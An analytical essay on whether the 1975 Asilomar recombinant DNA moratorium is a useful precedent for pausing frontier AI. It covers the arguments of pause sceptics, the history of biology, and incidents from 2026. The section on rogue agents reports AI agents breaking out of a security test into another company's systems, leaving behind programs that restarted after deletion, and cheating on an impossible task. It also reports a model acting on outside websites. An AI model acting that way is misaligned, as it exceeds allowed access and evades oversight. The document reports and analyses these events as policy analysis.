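# Why opponents of an AI pause say biotech moratoria do not transfer to AI

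## The biology moratoria and how they entered the AI pause debate

A moratorium is a halt that its proponents expect to be temporary. The best-known one in science began in July 1974, when eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Their colleagues complied, about 150 scientists met in California the following February, and most of the work then resumed under safety rules. Since 2023, people who want to halt the development of frontier AI models (those among the most capable at a given time) have cited biology as evidence that a field can stop in time. Pause sceptics, who think such a halt unnecessary, unworkable or harmful, reply that AI lacks the features that made the halt in biology possible.

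### The recombinant DNA moratorium

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to splice genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to genes from a bacterium. Janet Mertz, a student in Berg's laboratory, planned to grow SV40 genes in *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed that step. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991), who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the controversy, traces the wider alarm to June 1973, when Herbert Boyer told a conference about an enzyme that made splicing easy. Attendees voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the academy gave the job to Berg.

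Berg's committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. The first was building new plasmids (small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that might give a strain antibiotic resistance or toxins it did not already have. The second was joining DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to plasmids or other self-copying DNA. The committee asked only for careful thought about plans to link animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the NIH to appoint an advisory committee on the hazards and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

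The request was narrow, and the signatories acknowledged that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments. They set no end date for the halt, which was to last until someone had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading.

Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium despite widespread consternation. Both had helped organise the meeting that followed and had reason to remember the episode favourably, but later histories agree with them on this point.

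The meeting opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 90 participants were American and about 60 came from twelve other countries. They spent most of three days on technical talks and arguments over draft rules, and on the third evening a panel of lawyers alarmed them by describing legal liability. On the last morning Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge in England, pressed for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The participants agreed overwhelmingly. Four or five people then opposed the organisers' full statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter. According to the magazine Distillations, he later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

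The halt lasted a little over seven months, counting from 18 July 1974, when the committee released its letter to the press. Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe. The halt ended because the participants agreed to match each experiment's precautions to its estimated risk and to revise the estimates as evidence came in. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels.

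| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions (each level adds to the one above) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not ordinarily exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
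| Moderate | Growing DNA from animal viruses or primates in bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, host bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Extending the antibiotic resistance of a virulent human pathogen | Airlocks, showers on exit, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested hosts that cannot grow elsewhere |

The weakened hosts mattered most because a strain that dies outside the laboratory limits the harm from a leak even when the physical barriers fail. The few experiments that stayed off limits used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, genes for toxins, or cultures of more than ten litres that could make a harmful product. The moratorium therefore continued in a narrower form after 27 February 1975.

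An NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. After sixteen months of further argument, NIH (1976) released full guidelines on 23 June, which were stricter than the conference had recommended. They graded physical precautions from P1 to P4 and the weakened host bacteria from EK1 to EK3. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, biologists expected about one in 100 million EK2 bacteria to survive outside the laboratory.

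The guidelines were not law, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could stop paying, which gave scientists a strong reason to comply. Between 1976 and 1979, members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the work and passed none of them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Scientists also followed the rules less completely than they had followed the halt. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, mentions a breach at the University of California, San Francisco, during the race to clone the insulin gene. The NIH began easing its requirements in January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had produced no harmful effects. The seven-month halt therefore led to almost four years of strict rules, and both should probably count as part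 of the precedent.

### How the comparison reached AI

Writers on AI were interested in the 1975 conference some years before the call for a pause. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, compared it with early work on AI risk to judge whether that work was unrealistically ambitious. Grace, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the danger from recombinant DNA was probably less novel than the danger from AI. Grace also found that concern about recombinant DNA had stronger support from leading biologists than concern about AI had from leading AI researchers.

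By 2023 more leading AI researchers had come to support a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It proposed that developers and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It also said that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

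The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" appeals to precedent at the end: "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society." The signatories add that it can do the same with AI. Their fifth note lists human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research and eugenics as examples, but not recombinant DNA.

Germline editing, the current form of germline modification, alters the genes of eggs, sperm or embryos so that later generations inherit the change. Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn how it might evolve in nature.

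The letter's list is odd because few of its examples resemble a pause, and it omits the one that best matches what the signatories wanted. Eugenics was a programme for controlling who has children, and its opponents do not intend to resume it once safety protocols improve. Scientists have mostly held back from cloning and germline editing, with no date for resuming. Gain-of-function research comes closer to a pause, since the US government withheld funding from some of it between 2014 and 2017. The signatories wanted a short halt to specified experiments while experts wrote the rules for resuming, and the closest match is the moratorium on recombinant DNA. People who bring that case into the debate are giving the letter a better precedent than any it cites. *Trust in Science*, a paper on germline editing, likens the call for a ban on that practice to the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, because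 in both episodes scientists published a call for a ban and then refined it at a larger conference.

The pause letter mentions Asilomar because it quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of aims and values for AI research that came out of a 2017 meeting. The Future of Life Institute organised that meeting at the same conference centre as the 1975 meeting. There was no moratorium to lift in 2017 and the meeting did not impose one, so endorsing its principles is no evidence either way about whether the 1975 model suits AI.

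In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held an AI Pause Debate with essays on both sides. Two sceptics of a pause contributed essays. Nora Belrose, then a researcher at the open-source AI group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would probably backfire. Matthew Barnett, then at the research institute Epoch, considered the possibility of a pause that never ends, and divided biology's moratoria into two kinds.

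Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun had made their case that spring, outside the forum. Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, discussed the 1975 Asilomar conference directly and denied that AI poses the kind of danger the biologists feared. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to slowing research and preferred to regulate products. Most of what LeCun and Belrose say is about pauses in general. It is relevant to the comparison with biology, but neither explains in detail why the Asilomar precedent would not transfer to AI.

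The comparison came back in October 2026, after some heads of AI companies had themselves begun asking for a slowdown. In *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, Fountain (2026) asked on the US public radio network NPR whether AI leaders could follow the scientists' example. Fountain described the difficulty as a collective action problem, in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. Here & Now covered the same theme on public radio a day later, in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026).

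### The form of the sceptics' argument

Sceptics seldom set out their reasoning in steps. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

1. The biology moratoria worked because certain conditions held.
2. Those conditions do not hold for AI.
3. So the biology moratoria are no evidence that an AI pause would work.

Sceptics differ on what the "certain conditions" were. Candidates include a danger that a laboratory could physically contain, a small research community with one main funder, and little money at stake. Some of these historical claims are weaker than they seem. Yi points out that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium, and that Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. A sceptic would therefore be wrong to say that the biologists could stop because nobody stood to profit,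 and would have to argue instead that the sums were tiny compared with those in AI today.

If both premises are true, the analogy with biology no longer supports an AI pause, but the pause still has to be judged on other evidence. Similarly, if mice absorb a drug in a way that humans do not, a cure in mice is no longer a reason to expect one in people, but researchers would still have to study people to find out whether the drug works. An AI pause might even rest on conditions that biology never had. The signatories of the pause letter wanted regulators to track large pools of computing power, and the biologists of 1974 had nothing comparable to track.

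A sceptic who draws the stronger conclusion that an AI pause would fail has to show that no moratorium could work without the conditions. It is hard to see how the sceptic could show this from the record.

Only a handful of moratoria are available to compare, and several favourable conditions coincided in the recombinant DNA case, so nobody can say with much confidence which of them made that moratorium work.

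Advocates of a pause use the biology precedent for two purposes. Sometimes they use it to rebut the claim that no one can ever stop a promising technology. One real halt is enough for that, however much biology differs from AI. At other times they use it to argue that an AI pause would probably succeed, which requires the two fields to be similar. The sceptics' argument undermines only this second use. The sentence in the pause letter is short enough to be read either way.

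When sceptics say "Asilomar does not transfer", they can mean that a pause is not needed, that developers and governments could not agree on one, or that they could not end it well. People switch between these claims, which need quite different evidence.

Whether a pause is needed depends on the danger. If AI poses no danger comparable to what the biologists feared, a pause would waste time even if everyone obeyed it. The 1974 letter is awkward evidence for both sides, because its signatories acted on a risk that they could not demonstrate and that later proved very small.

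Whether anyone could agree on a pause depends on how many developers there are, how strongly they compete, and who can pressure them. A person can think AI is extremely dangerous and still believe that agreement is unachievable. For biology, the relevant facts are the size of the field in 1974 and the NIH's control over its funding.

One objection to an AI pause is that it might end badly, either by dragging on for decades or by finishing with a sudden jump in AI ability. This objection assumes that a pause has begun, so it adds little to the case of a sceptic who thinks agreement is impossible. The biologists ended their moratorium after seven months because they could sort experiments by estimated risk and assign a precaution to each. An AI pause would need a similar classification before anyone could say when to lift it.

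## Whether AI poses the kind of danger that justified the 1975 moratorium

Andrew Ng thinks that the biologists of 1975 were right to restrict their own research and that AI developers have no comparable reason to restrict theirs. He said so in an online conversation with Yann LeCun in April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter. The edited transcript is titled *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*.

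LeCun had been arguing that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. Ng agreed "almost entirely" and made a single exception, for recombinant DNA. He said that many of the people behind the pause letter were appealing to the 1975 conference (the letter itself does not mention it) and that the analogy was a poor one. He gave part of his reasoning there and part in reply to a question from the audience. Put together, it has four premises:

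1. Research on recombinant DNA could plausibly have created a new disease that escaped and infected people. Ng mentioned the work on monkey viruses, and said COVID had shown how terrible a pandemic is.
2. No government, however powerful, can shut off a pathogen after its release.
3. AI could escape in a comparable sense only if it had general intelligence, which is probably decades away. It would then also have to outsmart billions of people who did not want it to harm them.
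4. Governments can pass laws that make companies shut down their servers, so they could stop a harmful AI system fairly quickly.

Ng called the containment rules of 1975 "a good idea" but did not say whether he thought the same of the seven-month halt before them. A week later, in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* (2023), he called the pause letter's premises about harm "sensationalistic and unrealistic". He also doubted that six months would matter much on a "decades-long journey toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). He preferred to release products gradually, in a self-contained way, and to fix problems as they appeared.

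LeCun opposed a pause for reasons that had little to do with biology. He called the demand for delay "a new wave of obscurantism" because, in his view, research produces the knowledge that makes a technology safer. He also thought it premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe when nobody had a design for it, and asked how you can "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist". He thought governments should regulate products when they reach the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aircraft.

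When an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea, LeCun distinguished real harm from potential or imagined harm. He said that if a small trial of a product did real harm, its deployment should stop until the product was fixed, but this would not justify banning all AI research. The first cars lacked good brakes and seatbelts, which came later.

LeCun's distinction between products and research is hard to apply. In the same conversation, he said that GPT-4 was product development and that OpenAI had more or less stopped being a research laboratory. By that classification, the pause letter was aimed largely at products, since it concerned GPT-4's successors. He partly conceded this, saying that whether to stop product development "is a question". Perhaps he meant that governments should act only when a product is released. The distinction would then be between AI before and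 after release, and it would matter a good deal whether AI can do harm before release.

### What the biologists knew in 1975

Ng's first premise is true, but it makes the danger sound better established than it was. Nobody had fallen ill from recombinant DNA, and the 1974 letter rested on potential risk alone. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), a historian's account of the conference's fiftieth-anniversary meeting, describes James Watson heckling the 1975 participants that they "can't even measure" the risks. Watson thought there was no danger and that everyone should get on with their experiments. Most of the others decided that if they could not measure the risks, they should estimate them and take precautions. Watson proved closer to right about the size of the danger, but in 1975 he had no more evidence than they did.

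LeCun would restrict research only after it had caused harm. That test would have ruled out both the biology moratorium and the containment rules, since both restricted research before any trial had hurt anyone. Ng requires only a plausible path to harm, and the containment rules he praises meet that standard. The two men agreed about nearly everything else that day, and neither mentioned this difference.

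Before the 1975 meeting, Cobb relates, Sydney Brenner argued against waiting because accidents with the new techniques, unlike those on the road, would copy themselves and "could also be contagious". A car with bad brakes hurts the people near it, and the manufacturer can fit better brakes to the next one. With an organism that multiplies, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. LeCun's comparison with cars works for a technology whose early accidents stay small, so he needs to show that AI's early accidents will stay small. In 2023 he said only that there was "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies, but recombinant DNA was an earlier technology that did not fit his comparison with cars.

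The seatbelt argument also has a counterexample in biology. The participants at Asilomar wrote precautions for organisms that nobody had yet made, and revised them later. They could do this because the organisms would be new combinations of things they already understood. Biologists had studied *E. coli* for decades, and they knew what SV40 did to hamsters and how microbes got out of laboratories. The best defence of Ng's contrast is probably that every step towards harm was familiar in 1975, whereas in 2023 an AI catastrophe would have required a machine that did not exist.

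However, waiting for the machine risks leaving the debate too late. Cobb concludes from both meetings that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, because large financial interests make it very hard to restrict afterwards. Cobb thinks AI has already passed this point.

### Whether general intelligence is decades away

In 2023, Ng thought that general intelligence would "take decades probably" and that an AI able to outwit humanity was implausible for decades or even centuries. Three and a half years later, it is too early to refute those forecasts, but it is possible to see whether progress looks slow.

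On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision) had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The problem, which carried a $1 million prize, asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. On 23 September Anthropic announced a discovery in biology by agents running its Claude models. According to Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen, the agents had found the same system of viral enzymes that his team had spent four years studying.

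The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026), an issue of Ng's own newsletter, covers both announcements because of a quarrel over credit. Human researchers pursuing the same results had given their unpublished work to the companies' AI tools, and they suspect that this work helped the agents. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts. OpenAI said that the mathematicians' prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its system, but did not comment on earlier prompts. There is some doubt about how much the agents did unaided, but they can almost certainly now work on problems that occupy specialists for years.

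Neither result amounts to general intelligence. LeCun's evidence in 2023 was that no robot could clear a dinner table and no car could fully drive itself, and a proof about fluids is irrelevant to both. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), a report on a Korean news site, shows that he has kept to this view. It reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that outside mathematics and software, AI only reproduces knowledge people have already built up. He added that AI improves gradually, field by field, so a superhuman AI could not suddenly appear and rule humanity.

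His two exceptions are large. An AI system would need skill with software to break out of a computer network, and companies need the same skill to build better AI. He may still be right that machines require a new design before they can understand the physical world. But a sceptic who says "decades" in late 2026 has to explain why that design will take so long to find, which Ng barely had to do in 2023.

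### The rogue agents of 2026

Ng's third premise also contains a claim about what escape requires, and events in 2026 bear on it directly. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that OpenAI agents got out of a security test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some run by US government agencies, with "minimal real-world impact".

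This is far from what Ng had in mind. The July agents were trying to pass a test and did not overpower anyone. The Batch notes that they exploited flaws a skilled human could have found. Some programs they left at Hugging Face restarted after deletion, but The Batch lists agents that copy themselves from machine to machine among people's fears, not among the year's events.

Ng's comparison is lopsided, however, because he counts a microbe as having escaped when it leaves the laboratory and infects people, but an AI system only when it has outsmarted the human race. The biologists used a much lower standard. Cobb says that their discussion of accidental escape centred on the risk to laboratory workers. If leaving confinement and interfering with outsiders is enough, AI systems have already escaped, without general intelligence. But they have not multiplied and spread in the outside world,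 which was the part that worried Brenner.

By contrast, LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the incidents did not worry him and were "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test software. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly says in Nolan (2026), *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wants ‘no incidents’ of AI cybersecurity*, that stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far. The Batch also recommends better engineering over a pause.

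They are right that OpenAI could have stopped the July break-in. The company said that monitors which read a model's reasoning would have flagged it more than a day in advance, but were not switched on for those tests. Nobody had asked the agents to break into another company, so LeCun goes too far in saying that they did exactly as asked. OpenAI partly blamed their behaviour on training that had reinforced cheating.

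In 2023 LeCun also argued, citing an article he wrote with Tony Zador, that AI would not try to dominate people because it lacks the drive for dominance found in social animals. But an impossible task and a tendency to cheat were enough to produce the July agents' behavior without such a drive.

The July case is a problem for LeCun's rule about products, because the harm came from a company's internal testing of unreleased models. A regulator who waits for the product would not see that testing until too late. Calling the incidents preventable does not help much either, since leaks from biology laboratories are also preventable, and biologists wrote the containment rules to prevent them. If the sandboxes are as bad as LeCun says, AI developers are in roughly the position of the biologists of 1974, who stopped until they had better containment. LeCun can still reply that a leak of present-day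 AI does little damage. That is reasonable on the evidence of 2026, but it has to be argued again for each new generation of models.

### The off switch and published weights

Ng's claim that governments can shut AI down was tested on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The government later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Ng was right that a government can shut down a model that runs on one company's servers, which no government could do to a virus.

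Even there, the switch helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it cannot undo what a system has already done. The June order also stopped people from using two models, which is much less than stopping a company from training the next one.

A model with open weights is a much harder case. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. A government can order the developer to take the file down, but it cannot recall the copies, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. Ng's second premise, about pathogens, then applies to AI almost word for word. Unlike pathogens, however, weights do not copy themselves. People have to download them and pay for the hardware to run them.

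Ng and LeCun both touched on this in 2023 without connecting it to the off switch. Ng called Meta's release of its LLaMA model "a great thing". LeCun expected useful models to run on modest hardware before long, possibly on phones. Huang combined the two ideas in October 2026, when he said that AI was "completely in our control" while touring Europe to promote open-source models. He wants developers to seal agents in secure containers, much as browsers isolate websites from the rest of a computer. Containers protect the people who use them, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it can run it without one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has warned of a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open-source models. His company competes with those models, so he has an interest in saying so, but that doesn't affect the point about recall.

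Another common objection to a pause is that AI has spread too widely for anyone to stop it. The entrepreneur Max Hodak made a version of this objection on a panel in November 2026, after the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had called for a pause. According to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Hodak said that a ban on AI training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". A ban would need that much surveillance only if a great many people could train dangerous models in secret.

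A sceptic cannot argue that a model has spread too widely to stop and also rely on an off switch for that same model. Ng's reassurance about the off switch holds only if the authorities can find and shut down every copy, in which case the model has not spread too widely to stop.

The two claims are compatible if they concern different models. Governments can switch off the frontier models that a few companies run on their own servers, but they cannot recall open models already on thousands of private machines. This probably describes late 2026 accurately, but it supports the sceptic's case less than either claim did alone. The pause letter asked for a halt only at the frontier, where by this account there are few developers and governments could enforce one. For open models, any precaution has to come before publication, as it had to come before the release of a microbe. Because open models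 lag behind frontier models, an ability that a government can switch off today may later appear in an open model that it cannot recall.

Ng's position need not be contradictory. One government can shut down one company's servers after an accident far more easily than every developer can agree to stop before one happens. In the same conversation, Ng called a pause impractical because laboratories and countries were competing, an objection that would hold however dangerous AI turned out to be.

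## Whether AI developers and rival states could agree to stop

A biologist who stopped work in 1974 risked letting a colleague publish first. An AI company that stops may lose its customers, and a government that makes its companies stop may give a rival state an economic and military lead. Opponents of a pause argue that the biologists had little money at stake, few people to persuade and no hostile state to monitor, and that AI developers have none of these advantages.

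### Why a state might refuse or cheat

Ng mentioned competition between laboratories and countries only briefly. Belrose discussed it more fully in the 2023 forum debate, arguing that a pause would need a binding treaty among all the governments that could develop powerful AI, because progress would continue in any country that stayed out. Each government would have a reason to stay out, or to sign and continue in secret, since it could gain great wealth and military power while the others paused. The pause would also create new competitors, as governments outside it spent more on AI to overtake the countries inside. Belrose expected the researchers least worried about safety to join laboratories based in those outside countries, which they could do remotely.

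Governments might still hold back if they thought AI dangerous enough. Belrose doubted that anyone could persuade all of them, especially within three to ten years, and noted that China was among the countries most optimistic about AI. The international ban on chemical weapons did not change Belrose's mind, because Belrose thought chemical weapons offer far less military advantage than AI would. Belrose argued that AI might be worth even more than nuclear weapons because it has so many uses, and therefore expected governments to build it as fast as they could, as the major powers did with the atomic bomb.

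Barnett, in the same debate, compared AI with tax havens. Most governments want to tax capital at a reasonable rate, but any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the others. Governments have tried several times to end the practice, but havens persist because they profit from it. Barnett thought a country that broke an AI pause would gain far more than a tax haven does, so a long pause would probably fail without something like a world government.

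A tax haven takes other governments' revenue without harming itself, so it gains by undercutting them whatever they do, whereas a country that built a catastrophic AI would suffer with everyone else. If its government believed this, it would prefer to hold back as long as the others did, and its main difficulty would be trusting them. This is the collective action problem that Fountain described on NPR, and it is easier to solve than the tax haven problem. The sceptics' argument therefore depends less on the comparison with tax havens than on Belrose's doubt that governments can be convinced of the danger.

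Barnett was also considering a pause of more than ten years. A country that refused to join a six-month halt would have much less time to benefit. However, a six-month lead is probably worth more now than it was in 2023, because AI does a growing share of AI development.

### Money in 1975 and in 2026

Companies took an interest in recombinant DNA before anyone had made a product with it. Cobb names Merck, General Electric and Searle among the firms whose scientists came to Asilomar. In November 1974, Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), secretly filed a patent application on a technique that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had developed. Both men had signed the letter asking for the moratorium.

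Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to discover the application a few weeks before the meeting. But according to Yi, Niels Reimers of Stanford's licensing office had already approached Berg about patenting in 1974, and Berg had expressed reservations. In January 1975 John Morrow, first author on one of the key papers, wrote to Berg about the application and asked Cohen and Boyer how they could patent work funded mainly by the NIH. By February, Stanford's biochemists were discussing how it would look for the university to seek a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". They considered abandoning the application, but it went ahead.

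Berg kept quiet about it, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar*. But a few participants knew, and one who asked Cohen about it at the meeting got no answer. Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025) notes that sixteen journalists were there. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like "a way of getting rich quick".

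The secrecy around the patent probably helps the sceptics' case. The participants could trust one another's motives partly because most of them did not know about the patent, whereas everyone at a meeting on AI would know roughly what the companies are worth. Cohen and Boyer also gave up little by waiting, because their patent application protected a method they had already invented, while an AI company that paused would have no such protection against a competitor that kept training.

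The sums are also much larger in AI. The patent earned about $255 million over its term, according to South Seattle Emerald, and Genentech started work on insulin in 1976 with $100,000 of venture capital. Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $255 million in less than a day and a half. The gap remains large after adjusting for inflation.

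Even the small sums of the 1970s strained the rules. Yi describes how Axel Ullrich, a young UCSF researcher in the race to clone the insulin gene, broke them in early 1977 by using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the clones and destroyed them only later. An observer of Boyer's laboratory in this period wrote that among its young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". The rules were aimed at natural DNA from animals and viruses, so Genentech avoided them lawfully by arranging for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene.

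Both episodes came about two years after the halt ended, when scientists could see a product. They suggest that the timing of the moratorium mattered as much as the amount of money, and Berg came to a similar view. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, he asked whether another such meeting could resolve the controversies of that time. He thought that seeking consensus among such opposed views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation" (quoted in InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*). He also argued that publicly funded scientists should act early in a technology's life, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. By that standard, the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause was already late.

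The biologists also had a selfish reason for restraint. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's recollection that they feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology", and Cobb agrees that many accepted the safety rules to avoid harsher ones from the federal government. Incentives other than profit therefore matter too. If AI companies expected a severe law, they might find a modest agreement among themselves attractive.

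### The number of developers

The sceptics' case is weakest on the number of parties involved. The 1975 conference was small, but the moratorium had to restrain every laboratory in the world with the right enzymes and bacteria. Most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). A halt at the frontier of AI would have to restrain perhaps a dozen companies, most in the United States or China.

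Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied abandoned technologies for the research group AI Impacts, argued in a 2023 reply to Belrose and Barnett that a regulator would have few organisations to deal with, because only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of the AI supply chain. Belrose would answer that a pause attracts newcomers. However, they would need years and a great deal of money to reach the frontier.

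The biologists had a common funder, the NIH, whereas frontier AI companies get their money from customers and investors. No single funder can discipline all of these companies, so a halt would need either a law or an unusual degree of trust between competitors.

Some advocates of a halt accept this and use Asilomar to support a narrower claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the conference as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept bans on research, especially when they face new threats they are not sure they can contain. The treaty itself would impose a mandatory ban on some research into better AI methods and more efficient chips, and the commentary predicts that most researchers would obey because they want to be "law-abiding, gainfully employed citizens". The record in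 biology is fairly good evidence that individual researchers would comply, but much weaker evidence about how governments would behave.

### The Soviet weapons programme

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the 1975 conference by ruling out any discussion of biological weapons, although he called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare". One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineered organisms for military use. Cobb writes that the organisers left this out because the participants disagreed about whether any limit on research violated the freedom of inquiry.

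By then, many states had signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, including the Soviet Union. At the same time, the Soviet Union was starting a huge expansion of its weapons programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Part of the programme, called FERMENT, used recombinant DNA, and Cobb dates its launch to before the Asilomar meeting. Members of the Soviet delegation were involved in the weapons work. South Seattle Emerald describes how the three scientists hid this and encouraged their hosts to think Soviet biology was far behind.

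The 1974 moratorium took place amid rivalry between states. A sceptic who says otherwise is wrong about the history, though the true history supports the sceptic's case better. Belrose had warned that states would sign an agreement and carry on in secret, and the Soviet Union did exactly that with a technology it thought valuable in war. The National Library of Medicine calls the moratorium "universally observed", which is fair for the laboratories that outsiders could see. FERMENT does not prove that Soviet scientists carried out a forbidden experiment during those seven months, but if they had, probably nobody in the West would have known.

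The biologists could accept that uncertainty because their rules protected people from accidents in ordinary laboratories. Wearing gloves made a technician in California safer even if a laboratory in Siberia ignored the rules. An AI pause is more fragile if, as many of its advocates fear, a single developer could cause a worldwide catastrophe.

The Soviet cheating succeeded because the 1972 convention was weak and American intelligence was poor. Cobb calls the convention "largely toothless", and Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s as meagre and often dubious. They add that a US deception campaign in the late 1960s falsely hinted at a secret American weapons programme, which may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. Each government was guessing about the other, and an AI agreement would probably fare better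 only if each side could check on the other's large training runs.

### Whether germline editing was easy to give up

Germline editing is a more recent test of restraint. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them immune to HIV, using CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point. KQED (2018) reported that the organisers of an international summit in Hong Kong that week called his claim "deeply disturbing" and his conduct irresponsible.

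The organisers refused to endorse a moratorium, however, and thought it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials. Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter and chaired the summit, said that "draconian bans would be antithetical to the goals of science". Feng Zhang, who helped develop CRISPR, had called for a moratorium on implanting edited embryos when the summit opened, but accepted the outcome afterwards. More than 100 activists, bioethicists and scientists wanted governments and the United Nations to impose a moratorium.

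China acted more firmly than the summit. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, recalls in the Berggruen Institute's *The Humility Of Bioscientists* (2026) that the authorities closed He Jiankui's laboratory, cancelled his funding and jailed him, which "made it clear that this was not acceptable". This is useful evidence for advocates of a pause, because a government punished one of its own scientists for breaking an international norm. But the punishment came after the twins were born, and the experiment was easy to discover because He Jiankui had announced it.

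China also had little to lose from a moratorium on germline editing, because a government that allowed such editing now would gain almost nothing over its rivals for a generation. Doudna says that scientists do not know which genes to change for most traits and cannot yet guarantee the safety of editing embryos. She notes that some families with an inherited disease can use IVF and choose an embryo without it. Craig Venter, who helped to map the human genome, thinks the knowledge needed to rewrite it responsibly is decades or even centuries away.

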